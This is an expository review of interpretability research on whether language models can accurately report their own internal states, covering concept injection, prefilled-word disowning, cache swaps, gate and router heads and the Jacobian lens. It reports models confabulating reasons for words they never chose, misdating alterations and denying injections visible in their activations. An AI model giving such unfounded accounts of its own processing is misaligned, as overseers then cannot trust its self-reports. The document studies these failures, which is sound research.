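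A single report can combine claims from different sources. If a model says "I notice something unusual, and I think someone injected a thought about bread", an internal anomaly may have produced the first claim. The idea of an injection may come from the prompt, which mentions injections, and the injected vector may have made the word "bread" more likely. Gemma's replies to the obsessive prompt suggest that a model can claim an injection when something unusual is happening but nothing was injected.

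### A general shift towards "yes"

An injection might also produce a "yes" without the model detecting anything. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B. They injected a concept while the model processed a sentence, asked whether it had detected an injected thought there, and compared the scores (logits) it gave to "YES" and "NO":

ΔL = logit(YES) − logit(NO)

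A positive ΔL means "YES" is more likely than "NO". Without an injection, ΔL was −3.96, so the model strongly preferred "NO". The strongest injection at the first layer raised ΔL by 3.19. This counted as a correct detection in 97.3% of cases when measured against the model's usual preference, although on average the model still slightly preferred "NO".

The researchers then repeated the injections but, like Lindsey, asked unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. ΔL rose by 3.22. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts for the two kinds of question were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.999. In this model, a shift towards "YES" showed that something had affected the answer, but not that the model had detected an injection.

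The same model did much better when a shift towards "YES" could not help. Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. With the best setting, the model chose correctly in 88% of trials, compared with 10% by chance. It also identified the stronger of two injections up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Both abilities were largely limited to injections in the first few layers.

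Information about the injection therefore reached the model's answer, but the yes-or-no question did not reveal it. Claims about intensity, such as Opus 4.1's description of an "overly intense" thought, are also more plausible in principle because of the comparison of strengths.

### Injections that weaken any firm answer

*Introspection or entropy?*, a blog post about 14 open models, proposes the more general explanation that an injection makes a model less certain of its answer, which moves ΔL towards zero. A model that usually gives a firm "NO" would then appear to shift towards "YES", even though it had only become less certain.

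If this explanation is right, the shift should reverse when the usual answer is "YES". The experiment therefore included questions such as "Is the Earth round?" and "Was this a control trial?" Results for individual models were mixed, and some moved in the direction opposite to the prediction. Across questions, though, strong preferences for either answer tended to weaken, and the model's usual preference predicted much of the shift.

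In another test, the researcher asked a model about one concept while injecting a vector for a different one. For example, the question might be whether the model detected a thought about oceans when the vector stood for masquerades. None of the 14 models showed a statistically significant preference for "YES" when the two concepts matched. The post suggests that a model first says "yes" because it is less certain, then names the right concept because the vector still makes that word more likely.

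However, a model that detects an anomaly without identifying its content would also fail this test. Lederman and Mahowald argue that Qwen and Llama detect anomalies in this way. The mismatch is evidence against access to the concept, but it does not show that the first "yes" reflected only uncertainty.

The post also questions Lindsey's control, in which injections did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. Suppose an injection raises ΔL by 3 on two questions. On a question where ΔL starts at −10, the probability of "YES" relative to "NO" rises from 0.005% to 0.09%, so the answer would almost always still be "NO". On one where it starts at −1.5, the probability rises from 18% to 82%. Counting answers could therefore miss a general shift toward "yes" that changes the answer only when the model is already fairly uncertain.

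This is a gap in the evidence from Claude, but uncertainty alone doesn't easily explain the rest of that evidence. Opus 4.1 rarely reported random vectors, even when they were very long, so any loss of certainty would have to depend on the vector's direction as well as its size. Macar and colleagues considered shallow explanations of this kind for Gemma and concluded that it has a genuine mechanism for detecting anomalies, because they could trace and alter the steps from the injection to the answer.

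The two accounts may partly describe the same process. Injections weaken the gates in Gemma that promote "No", which could make the model less certain of "No" on other questions too. Researchers could test this by recording the activity of these gates while the model answers factual questions, with and without an injection.

### Eight models and three controls

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, combined several controls in one study of eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, making more than 78,000 measurements. Ferrara gave the models questions from twelve standard benchmarks, altered part of their computation, and asked them whether anything had changed. The alterations included zeroing, scaling and replacing activations, but not adding a known concept.

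A report had to pass three comparisons. Sham runs, in which nothing was altered, would expose a model that always answers "yes". Random alterations, meant to disturb the output as much as the real one, tested whether the model was only responding to damage. The third comparison was with an unaltered copy of the model that was given only the visible text. If the report was no more accurate than the copy's, it may have contained no information beyond what the text provided.

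No model reliably distinguished real alterations from sham ones. In the largest set of trials, the AUROC (the same measure as the AUC used for probes) was 0.5007, almost exactly chance. Ferrara calculated that any advantage over chance was smaller than 0.15 percentage points.

That precise limit applies only to Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, the two models that supplied all 11,216 pairs of trials in this set. The comparison of all eight models used 508 pairs. There, Qwen never reported a change, while Mistral reported one in 95% of altered runs and 90% of sham runs. A model that always gives the same answer scores exactly 0.5, regardless of how much information its activations contain.

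Ferrara trained probes on the activations to check that there was something to report. The probes distinguished altered from sham runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral at the altered layer, and made no errors on the 48 test examples in later layers. Ferrara also fine-tuned a copy of Qwen to report alterations. The copy was right in all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs when tested on directions it had not seen in training.

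The fine-tuned copy shows that the test can detect accurate reporting. Fine-tuning may have created a new path from the activations to the answer, though, so the result doesn't show that the original Qwen had an ability it wasn't using. Finding a trace of the injection with a probe also doesn't show that the model can use that trace, because one can remain even in an untrained network. In the untrained networks that Rubin and colleagues tested, a probe still identified the altered sentence in 21.5% of cases after 256 further tokens, compared with 10.9% in trials without an injection.

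Ferrara concludes that the information is lost between the activations and the verbal report. The results fit this conclusion for the alterations tested, but they don't show where along the way the loss occurs.

### A signal in the stated confidence

Each model also had to state its confidence in its answer, and Qwen's confidence carried some information about whether a run had been altered. Qwen always answered that nothing had changed, but its average confidence was 0.86 in sham runs and 0.62 in altered ones. Its confidence distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.647, which means that a randomly chosen altered run would have lower confidence than a randomly chosen sham run about 65% of the time.

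Qwen had the clearest such signal of the eight models, though Ferrara did not correct for selecting the largest result. The 95% interval, 0.572 to 0.723, still excludes chance. One other model, GLM-4-9B, showed a weaker effect.

This result also fits the entropy explanation, since the alteration made Qwen less confident in its "no" without turning it into a "yes". Qwen need not have recognised the alteration for this to happen. A user who saw a single confidence of 0.62 could not tell whether someone had altered the model or the question was just difficult.

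Other models' answers also seemed to respond to disturbance in general. Phi-4 reported a change in 58% of runs with a random alteration, compared with about 30% of runs with the intended one. Seven of the eight models showed a difference in this direction. Ferrara managed to match the two alterations by their effect on the output only for Qwen, so in some of the other models the random alteration may have been more disruptive.

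### Why Claude and the open models may differ

Most of the negative results come from models much smaller than those in which others have found introspective reports. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), a follow-up by some of Hahami's group, confirms the shift towards answering "yes" in small models but notes that it was absent from the large Claude models Lindsey tested. Across six Llama and Gemma models, the ability to locate an injection became reliable at 2 to 3 billion parameters and generally improved with size.

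Size can't be the whole explanation. *Introspection or entropy?* tested 14 models, including one with 235 billion parameters. Within the Qwen family, the shift on the detection question was 4.14 larger than the shift on factual questions in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but 2.83 smaller in one with 32 billion. Macar and colleagues found detection without false alarms in Gemma3-27B, which is small enough for researchers outside the large companies to run.

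Accuracy also depends on where the injection is made. Moving it six layers later cut OLMo's accuracy by more than half, and Rubin and colleagues warn that a poor result at one site does not show a general inability. Hahami's group found the same dependence on early layers, while Opus 4.1 did best with injections about two thirds of the way through the model.

These findings contradict each other less than they seem to. When researchers alter a single sentence, later layers have to carry the information from that sentence to the answer, and a late injection leaves few layers to do this. Lindsey's injections continued through the reply, so the change was already present where the model formed its answer, and a late injection could still affect it. Ferrara altered only tokens in the prompt, mostly at layer 16. A smaller set of trials on three of the models covered layers 8 to 31 and was also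 negative, so the choice of layer probably does not explain the whole result.

The kind of change may matter more. Lindsey's successes involved vectors for familiar concepts, while Opus 4.1 was poor at noticing random vectors. An activation set to zero or scaled down does not represent a concept either. If models mainly detect concepts that do not fit the context, as the results of Zou and colleagues suggest, we should expect them to miss many of Ferrara's alterations. Ferrara's negative result would then be compatible with Lindsey's positive one.

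Small changes in the prompt also had large effects. Opus 4.1 rarely recognised a concept when the prompt left out the explanation about injected thoughts. Singh and colleagues tried two wordings, and Qwen3-32B detected injections with only one of them. Ferrara's models had to answer in a fixed data format straight after a benchmark question, and some often failed. Excluding the unusable replies gave a tiny positive result, while counting them as no evidence of a change gave a small negative one.

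Lindsey's scoring was stricter in one respect, because a reply had to claim a detection and name the right concept. A shift towards "yes" would not be enough to pass on its own, but it might be if the injected vector also made the concept's name more likely to appear. Lindsey's requirement that the claim come no later than the name doesn't rule this out. The absence of false alarms doesn't either, since both effects occur only with an injection.

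To resolve the remaining doubts about Claude, researchers would need to compare its logits on detection questions with those on factual questions, stop the injection before the reply, and add the obsessive prompt. Singh and colleagues could not repeat Lindsey's experiment because they had no access to the Claude model's activations, but the obsessive prompt would be simple to try because it requires no such access. If Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought after reading that prompt, its "yes" would still be grounded in an unusual internal state, but the claim that someone had injected a thought would come from the prompt.

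## Reporting a past state: a disowned word and an altered position

In Lindsey's main injection experiment, software kept adding the vector while Claude answered, so the model was reporting on an ongoing change. Users more often ask about past events, such as whether the model meant to write a certain word. The model can answer from the visible text, or it can draw on the keys and values it stored at the time. To find out which it does, researchers have altered a model's earlier state, left the text unchanged and then asked the model about the past.

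### A word the model did not choose

Lindsey gave Claude models a short sentence, for example about a clock ticking on a wall, and asked which word came to mind. Lindsey then filled in the reply for them with a random word such as "bread". Text inserted into a model's reply this way is called a prefill. When asked whether they had meant to say the word or whether it was an accident, the models usually said, correctly, that it was an accident.

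They could have worked this out from the conversation alone, since "bread" has nothing to do with a clock. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9% to 35% of inserted passages that went against its preferences, with no false alarms. The main cue was a mismatch in style.

The models could also have used something they computed before the word appeared. While a model processes the request, it predicts the first word of its reply, and part of that computation remains stored. Lindsey calls the prediction an "intention" because the software normally picks the assistant's words from it.

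### Injecting the concept before or after the word

To test whether models consult this earlier state, Lindsey injected the concept of the prefilled word at the tokens of the sentence, so that the model's activations represented bread before "bread" appeared in the reply. Lindsey did this for 50 random pairs of sentence and word, at various layers and strengths, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each reply disowned the word. Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the word significantly less often when the concept was injected at certain layers than when there was no injection.

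Any disturbance might make a model less likely to call a word an accident, so Lindsey also tried vectors for unrelated words. The matching vector reduced denials more than these did. To test whether the injection had overwritten what the model read, Lindsey had the model copy out the sentence.

In the most informative control, Lindsey injected the matching vector after the prefill, at the tokens of the question "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?", and found no similar effect. If the vector worked by making the model more likely to talk about bread, or more agreeable in general, it should have worked at least as well this close to the answer. The model's answer about whether it meant the word therefore depends on its state at positions before the word.

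It is less certain what that state represents. An injection at the sentence's tokens can change the model's prediction for the reply, but it also changes how the model represents the sentence. When asked about "bread", the model might use the altered representation to work out only then that bread would be a natural association. It would then accept the word without using a stored prediction. Lindsey acknowledges that a model could use anything between the raw text and a finished prediction.

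In this experiment, injection worked best at a layer slightly more than halfway through Opus 4.1. Injections about two thirds of the way through, which had worked best for detecting injected thoughts, were not effective. Lindsey concludes that the model uses different mechanisms for the two tasks. The difference may arise because an injection changes the stored keys and values only in the layers above it, so a check that reads from layers just past the middle would miss anything injected at a higher layer.

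Lindsey suggests that "concordance heads" may perform the check. In these attention heads, the query would represent the word in the reply and the key the word the model had predicted, so the head would respond strongly when the two matched. The injection had the largest effect on Opus 4 and 4.1, but it affected many of the other Claude models to some degree.

### A grounded report that is false

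When Opus 4.1 accepted a prefilled word, it also invented a reason for having thought of it. In one of Lindsey's examples, the model confidently gave a plausible reason. In the "bread" example, it offered a strange explanation and then backed away from it. Lindsey still counted that reply as accepting the word, because the model first claimed to have meant it.

Suppose the model says, "I meant to say bread, because the sentence reminded me of a kitchen." The claim to have meant it is grounded, since the model would probably have called the word an accident if its earlier state had been different. But the claim is false, because Lindsey chose the word and wrote it into the reply. The explanation about the kitchen is a confabulation, since the bread representation came from the injected vector and not from a chain of associations.

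A report can therefore depend on a stored state in the right way and still be wrong about the past if someone has altered that state. Similarly, a person can read a forged diary aloud accurately and still misreport the events. Grounding experiments test the link between the state and the report, so an investigator also needs some assurance that the state has not been altered.

Psychologists have found a similar effect in people, called choice blindness. Petter Johansson and colleagues (2005) asked people to pick one of two portraits, then presented the rejected one as their choice. Many did not notice, and some gave reasons for a choice they had never made. However, the researchers had switched the photograph, not altered the participants' memory.

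### When the model makes the comparison

*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026), a follow-up in an open model, shows more precisely when the check happens. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-70B open-ended requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. Across 50 sampled replies to each request, the model mostly chose from a few topics, so it had largely settled on one before writing anything. The researchers then began its reply with an unlikely choice, "Haggis is", let it finish, and had it judge whether someone had prefilled the beginning.

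After the reply was complete, the researchers replaced the stored keys and values for the user's request with those from a request to describe haggis. They left the reply and its own activations unchanged. Before the swap, the model gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 on five topics. Afterward, the probability fell below 0.01 on four of them and to 0.16 on the fifth.

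The opposite swap made the model disown text it had written itself. This worked for all eight topics the researchers tried, though they counted a topic as a success if the swap worked at any one of several moments.

A swap after the reply could still reverse the verdict, so the model must make the comparison when it is about to report, not while it reads the prefill. The report therefore has two dates. The state the model consults formed while it processed the request, and the verdict "this was not mine" formed after the reply.

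Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret the stored state as the model's intended topic. However, the swap also replaces the model's record of what the user asked for. If the stored keys and values indicate a request to describe haggis, a model that kept no record of its own plans would still treat a reply about haggis as normal. Injecting a topic without changing the representation of the request would help distinguish these explanations.

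### A choice that was never stored

Sometimes there is no past state to consult. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a game that gives a model ten numbered options and tells it to choose one secretly. Until the model writes a number, every run has the same text and therefore the same internal state, so that state can't contain a choice specific to one run. The model's later answers were spread across all ten options.

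When the prompt instead established a particular secret choice, the model assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%, so it could retrieve a choice that existed. If a model in the original game says "I picked number seven earlier", it most likely makes the choice as it writes the number. Detecting this requires repeated runs from the same point, because a single answer can sound accurate even when no earlier choice was made.

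The food requests are different because Llama's state before the reply already favoured a few topics. So whether a model "had something in mind" depends on how far its state had narrowed the options. Researchers can measure this by sampling many replies.

### An injection the model denies

In the experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B described earlier, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues removed the injected concept before asking about it, so only its stored trace could affect the answer.

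When the prompt gave a plain description of the experiment, Qwen almost always denied that there was an injection. The probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added a document to the prompt that explained how stored keys and values make earlier states available to a transformer, followed by the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection, averaged over nine concepts, but only to 0.8% without one.

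If half of all trials contained an injection, these figures would make a "yes" from Qwen correct about 98% of the time. A "no" would be much less informative, because it would be wrong about 38% of the time.

Qwen's denials were also a poor guide to its internal state. After an injection, the logit lens gave "yes" a probability close to 100% around layer 60, before the signal weakened. *Small Models Can Introspect, Too* (Vogel, 2025), an earlier account of the same work, notes that the probability of "yes" also rose somewhat at these late layers without an injection. Logit-lens readings therefore need sham trials as much as the model's spoken answers do.

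### Does the information in the prompt have to be accurate?

The conference abstract by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues attributes the improvement to "accurate information about AI introspection mechanisms". The revised paper says only that the document argues introspection is possible, and its results support this more cautious wording. The researchers tried 24 combinations of documents and descriptions of the experiment. They scored each combination by averaging the rates of correct "yes" and correct "no" answers, so guessing would score 50%.

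With the document on introspection, Qwen scored 70% when the prompt correctly said that someone had changed its activations, and 84% when the prompt wrongly said that someone had fine-tuned its weights. It also scored 84% with a page of meaningless Latin filler instead, when the question was only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues point out that a model could answer this vaguer question just because the concept was still active, without detecting any interference.

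Some false information did reduce detection. In Vogel's tests with the concept "cat", the probability of "yes" after an injection was 53% when the prompt gave the correct location of the injection and 22% when it gave the wrong one. Filler of the same length as the document lowered the probability to 4%, so length does not explain the document's effect under that description.

The document had the opposite effect on Llama-3.3-70B, which scored 75% without it and 38% with it, largely because the model then reported an injection in 97% of trials that contained none. The text mainly made that model more likely to say "yes". Qwen2.5-72B scored 89% with the document, but other documents worked about as well.

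Random vectors of the same length raised the probability that Qwen would answer "yes" by an average of only 0.24 percentage points across 16 of the prompts, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors. The probability also hardly changed for factual questions with clear answers. For questions that Qwen found confusing, such as whether snakes have eyelids, it changed by up to 25.8 points, and under several prompts it changed more than it did for the question about injection. Uncertainty may therefore account for part of the effect.

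### How much of the concept survives in storage

The researchers also gave Qwen a numbered list of the nine concepts in random order and asked which one they had injected. Because the answer was a digit, a general urge to write "music" or "death" could not produce it. They read the answer with the logit lens at layer 62 of 64 and measured the result as mutual information, the amount by which the answer reduces uncertainty about the injected concept:

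I = H(answer) − H(answer | injected concept)

H is the uncertainty in bits. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would give log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, and random guessing would give 0. The result was 1.05 bits with the document on introspection and 0.61 bits without it.

Accuracy varied widely between concepts. Qwen's answer at layer 62 was right for 99.7% of "programming" injections and 95.6% of "truth" injections, but for less than 1% of "cats" and "bread" injections. "Programming" and "truth" were also common wrong answers, and together they made up about three quarters of all answers. The answer "love" was rarer and therefore more informative. It was eight times as likely after an injection of "love" as it was overall.

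These figures describe information inside the model two layers before the end, so they are not a success rate for reports a user would see. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues claim only that a trace of the concept persists and that later computation can use it to answer.

Qwen's "yes" also does not show when the injection occurred, because the prompt had already said which messages might contain it. The researchers know the timing from their own experimental design. A report can date an injection only if the model has to choose among several possible positions.

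### Which of ten positions?

Zou and colleagues set such a task for three open models. The prompt lists ten words, each with a label, and states that a researcher may have added a concept vector at one of them. The model must reply with the altered position's label or "none". Every version of a trial uses the same text, and only the first token of the reply counts, so the model cannot infer the answer from anything it has already written.

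The researchers used digits, letters and number words as labels, both in their usual order and shuffled. A model that answered "4" out of habit whenever the fourth word seemed odd would do badly with shuffled labels. These are the averages over all six sets of labels:

| Model | Correct position | Wrong position | "None" despite an injection | "None" without an injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 7.8% | 37.7% | 89.4% |
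| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 30.4% | 25.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 10.2% | 23.8% | 87.8% |

When they named a position after an injection, Qwen and Gemma were each right about 87% of the time, and LLaMA was right 59% of the time. Guessing at random among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time, so all three did far better than chance.

A user would not know whether an injection had taken place, so false alarms matter too. If half of all runs contained an injection, a position reported by Qwen or Gemma would be correct about 75% of the time, and a position reported by LLaMA about 40% of the time. In this setting, researchers can use a model's report to date an internal change to a single token position, and they can measure the error rate.

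The error rate varies greatly with details that should not matter. Gemma found the right position in 84% of trials with ordered digits but only 39% with shuffled number words. The results for unaltered runs are less precise than the others because they come from only 30 prompts per set of labels.

The conditions also favoured the models. Zou and colleagues chose the layer and strength that worked best for each model, and used only concepts that the models located well. They injected vectors three to six times as long as the activations they changed, and did so in the first few layers, which left many layers to carry the information forward. A faint state that arises naturally during a long conversation would probably be much harder to locate.

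Position may also be unusually easy to report. A simple probe by Rubin and colleagues identified the altered sentence in 99.1% of trials with a strong injection at the first layer of the released OLMo model.

### Gate heads and router heads

Zou and colleagues then traced how the models produce these answers by examining activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the reply. In the middle layers, runs where the model would name a position began to separate from runs where it would answer "none". Information about which position had changed became clear slightly later, increasing sharply at layer 24 of 36 in Qwen, 17 of 32 in LLaMA and 29 of 48 in Gemma.

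The researchers searched the middle layers for what they call gate heads, attention heads that affect whether a model reports any position. For each model, they selected 32 heads that suppress such reports when patched and an overlapping set of 32 that produce them. In runs with an injection, resetting the first set to its outputs from an unaltered run raised the rate at which Gemma answered "none" from 23.8% to 80.7%. In unaltered runs, copying in the second set's outputs from an injected run raised the rate at which Gemma named a position from 12.2% to 62.6%. Qwen and LLaMA changed in the same directions.

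Router heads help select which position the model names. Each model has only one or two of them, at the layer where the position becomes clear. After an injection, they attend more strongly to the token immediately after the altered word. Because that token comes later, it can already have picked up information from the altered word in earlier layers.

To separate the two roles, Zou and colleagues took gate-head outputs from a run with an injection at one position and router-head outputs from a run with an injection at another. They put both into an unaltered run. Qwen named the injection position from the router-head run in 38.0% of trials and the one from the gate-head run in 2.9%, and the other models gave similar results.

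The gate heads can also block a report even when information about the position is available. When the gate heads were reset but the router heads still supplied outputs from an injected run, Qwen answered "none" in 76.3% of trials. This resembles the denials of the larger Qwen model, whose last layers suppressed a "yes" that was visible in earlier layers. In both cases, the absence of a report is weak evidence that the model lacked the information.

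### Moving the reported position

In a further experiment, the researchers left the injection where it was and changed only where the router heads attended. For example, if they had injected a vector at the second word, they forced the router heads to attend entirely to the token after the seventh word. They did this by setting the attention weight A_ij, where i is the last token of the prompt, to 1 when j is that token and to 0 for all other j.

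The models often named the seventh word, although nobody had altered anything there. Averaged over all pairs of positions and sets of labels, Qwen named the position its attention had been redirected to in 63.2% of trials, LLaMA in 70.0% and Gemma in 36.0%. They named the true position in 1.6%, 3.9% and 27.6% of trials, respectively. Most of the remaining answers were "none". The redirection affected Gemma's answers less than the others', and with ordered digits Gemma still named the true position more often than the new one.

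The router heads seem to retrieve the label for the place they attend to. They do not simply push the model towards a fixed number, since the effect also appeared with shuffled labels. The gate heads can meanwhile respond to the real injection at the second word, which would explain why the model reports a change at all.

If the model answers "seven", it is right that something changed but wrong about when. These two parts of the answer depend on different internal states, so an experiment showing that the first is grounded would not show that the second is. The date is reliable only if the router heads attend to the place where the change occurred, which researchers can check by reading the heads' attention weights.

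## Words held in mind without being written

The experiments so far put a concept into a model by altering its activations, but an ordinary instruction can do something similar. Lindsey asked Claude models to copy out a sentence, and write nothing else, while thinking about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". The text gave no sign of whether a model had thought about the word, so the evidence had to come from its activations.

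### Thinking about aquariums

Lindsey made a vector for "aquariums" in the same way as for the injection experiments and compared it with the activation at each token of the copied sentence. The measure was cosine similarity:

cos(h, v) = (h · v) / (‖h‖‖v‖)

The result is 1 if the activation h and the concept vector v point in the same direction, and 0 if they are at right angles. Vectors for unrelated words provided a baseline.

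The similarity rose well above the baseline about two thirds of the way through Opus 4.1's layers, especially at certain tokens, though Lindsey saw no pattern in which ones. When the prompt told the model not to think about aquariums, the similarity was lower but still slightly above zero. All the Claude models in the experiment represented the word more strongly after "think" than after "don't think", and most still represented it above the baseline after "don't think".

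The sentence "If you think about aquariums, you will be rewarded" worked about as well as the direct instruction. Sentences that only mentioned the word, such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums", produced a much smaller difference between the positive and negative versions, or none.

In Opus 4.1, the word's representation faded to the baseline by the final layer, and Lindsey calls such a representation "silent". In the older Claude 3 models it remained above the baseline, more like an impulse to say the word. Lindsey suggests that more capable models may be more confident about the next word, whose representation then drowns out the other, so the fading need not be deliberate.

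Other researchers repeated the experiment on 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families. When told to think about the word, all of them represented it more strongly than the baseline, even one with only 270 million parameters. The difference in strength between the two instructions showed no clear trend with model size. This fits a simple mechanism Lindsey had proposed, in which the instruction marks the sentence as worth attending to, so attention heads carry more of the word's representation there. A model could do this without monitoring its own state.

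In the experiment, researchers measure a silent state but do not ask the model to report it. If someone asked Opus 4.1 afterwards whether it had been thinking about aquariums, it could answer "yes" just by rereading the instruction. To test whether the answer was based on the silent state, researchers would have to remove the representation of aquariums while leaving the instruction in place.

### The Jacobian lens

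Cosine similarity can only test for a concept that researchers have chosen in advance. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which needs no such choice. It lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, now or later.

Suppose we change an activation very slightly at one layer and position. This changes the final layer's output at the same position and at later ones. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each number in the output changes for a small change in each number in the activation. The researchers averaged these matrices over many positions in 1,000 passages of ordinary text:

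J_ℓ = average over t, t′ ≥ t and passages of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final layer's output at the same or a later position t′. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by this average and then apply the model's usual last steps:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The function "norm" rescales the vector, the matrix W_U turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens, the special case in which J_ℓ leaves the activation unchanged, works well in late layers, but the Jacobian lens also gives readable results in earlier ones.

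An activation may lead to a word in one text for reasons peculiar to that text. Averaging over many texts keeps the effects that recur, so the activation generally makes a word near the top of the list more likely, even if the model never writes it in this conversation.

In one example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to "Count to five and introspect deeply". While the model counted to five, the lens listed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. It also listed "thoughts", "AI", "claude" and "consciousness" until the last few layers, where the list switched to the next token.

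"Halfway" is fairly easy to interpret, since it describes the model's progress through the task. The words about introspection show that the model was representing the subject of the instruction, but not that it was examining its own processing. The lens lists words without showing how they relate to each other.

### Silent sums and unwanted thoughts

Gurnee and colleagues then used the lens on a copying task like Lindsey's. They told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the fragment "ook" in "crookedly", the lens's top word in a range of layers was "orange". When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones.

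Han and colleagues' objection that a probe may only be detecting the next word is weak here, because the next token was "edly", which the lens showed only in the final layers. The example also shows at which layers the steps of a silent calculation happened, with 3² worked out before the subtraction.

The concept almost never appeared in the lens when the prompt didn't mention it. A bare mention had nearly as much effect as an instruction to concentrate on it, and so did "do not think about" it. Telling the model that the concept was irrelevant to the task kept it out more effectively. "Don't think" may therefore fail largely because it has to name the thing to avoid, as when people try not to think of a white bear. But in the open models, the "irrelevant" wording gave no more control than Lindsey's prompts when measured by cosine similarity, so this result may depend on how researchers measure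 the thought.

Sonnet 4.5 also seemed to register the failure. When it was told to copy the sentence without thinking about the Golden Gate Bridge, the lens showed both "bridge" and "damn". Across 40 concepts, words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of such trials and "damn" in 82%. Before post-training, the figures were 17% and 30%. Neither kind of word appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept.

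A report such as "I tried not to think about the bridge, but I couldn't" might draw on this state. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively call it a trace of metacognition, but they have not shown that the failure caused these words. The instruction alone might have produced them. Suppression failed in nearly every trial, so there were hardly any successes to compare with the failures.

### Swapping one silent word for another

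A word in the lens might be a by-product that affects nothing. To find out, the researchers exchanged one word's representation for another's and watched what the model wrote. They took the lens vectors of the two words as the columns of a matrix V, and measured how much of each the activation h contained:

c = V⁺h  and  h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, which recovers the two amounts c, and σ exchanges them. Everything else in the activation stays the same.

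In one test, Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model wrote it. When researchers swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby", the model named rugby. Across fourteen categories, such swaps brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials, although it was never among the ten most likely before the swap.

The lens is defined by effects on output, so its link to what a model says is partly built into the method. The same vectors also affect reasoning that the model never writes down, which is more surprising. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model must first identify the animal. The lens showed "spider", and swapping it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a hidden step like this, swapping the step put the matching new answer first in 54% of cases for Haiku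 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swaps of the hidden step had to happen earlier in the layers than swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17%. This suggests that the model used the step before it had worked out the answer, which is evidence against the possibility that the vector for "spider" could have contained some of the answer "8".

The researchers also tested whether other representations of a concept could have the same effect. They define the "J-space" as the set of vectors formed by adding a few lens vectors, usually no more than 25. They made concept vectors by other methods and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. For the naming task, the part inside held only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, a measure of its size.

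| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: new item in the top five | Hidden step: new answer comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the concept vector inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the relevant lens words held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row is the most informative. Much of the remainder's effect on the hidden step disappeared when the remainder could no longer change the relevant words in the J-space, which means this part of the effect had come through those words.

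The lens can also follow a longer calculation. Opus 4.5 correctly computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 as 49. The number 21 reached the top of the lens's list about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only near the end. Activation patching confirmed that these layers mattered for the calculation. If the model then explained that it had added, doubled and added seven, the steps and their order would match what it had computed.

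Another experiment applied the lens to reports of injected thoughts. The researchers wrote a claim of detection into Sonnet 4.5's reply without injecting anything. The model was then most likely to name "elephant", much as Qwen tends to name "apple". The lens already showed "elephant" at a comma in the user's message, after the words "If so". When the researchers injected the lens vector for "lightning" into that message, the model named lightning at the right place in its reply and no earlier. The default guess may therefore come from a representation the model stored while reading the prompt, before it began to answer.

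### Which processes a model can report

Gurnee and colleagues propose that the J-space acts as a workspace, holding a small selection of what the model represents in a form that many later computations can use, while most processing happens outside it. They estimate that about 25 lens vectors are active at a time and account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. A small component can have a large effect, so this percentage does not measure how much of the computation the model can report.

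The better evidence comes from tasks that use the same information in different ways. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the lens. The model then answered "French" when asked for the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence. The results were similar across eight passages.

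The separation was even clearer with line breaks. To continue a text with lines of even width, a model has to track how many characters it has written. While Sonnet 4.5 did this, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked the model for the line width, numbers appeared in the lens and it answered 46. The same swap then changed its answer to 65.

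Suppose the model broke the line and then explained, "I stopped because the line was 46 characters long." The number could be correct, and the model did use the line's length. But the number in the explanation would come from a representation that formed after the break, because someone asked, so changing that representation would not have moved the break.

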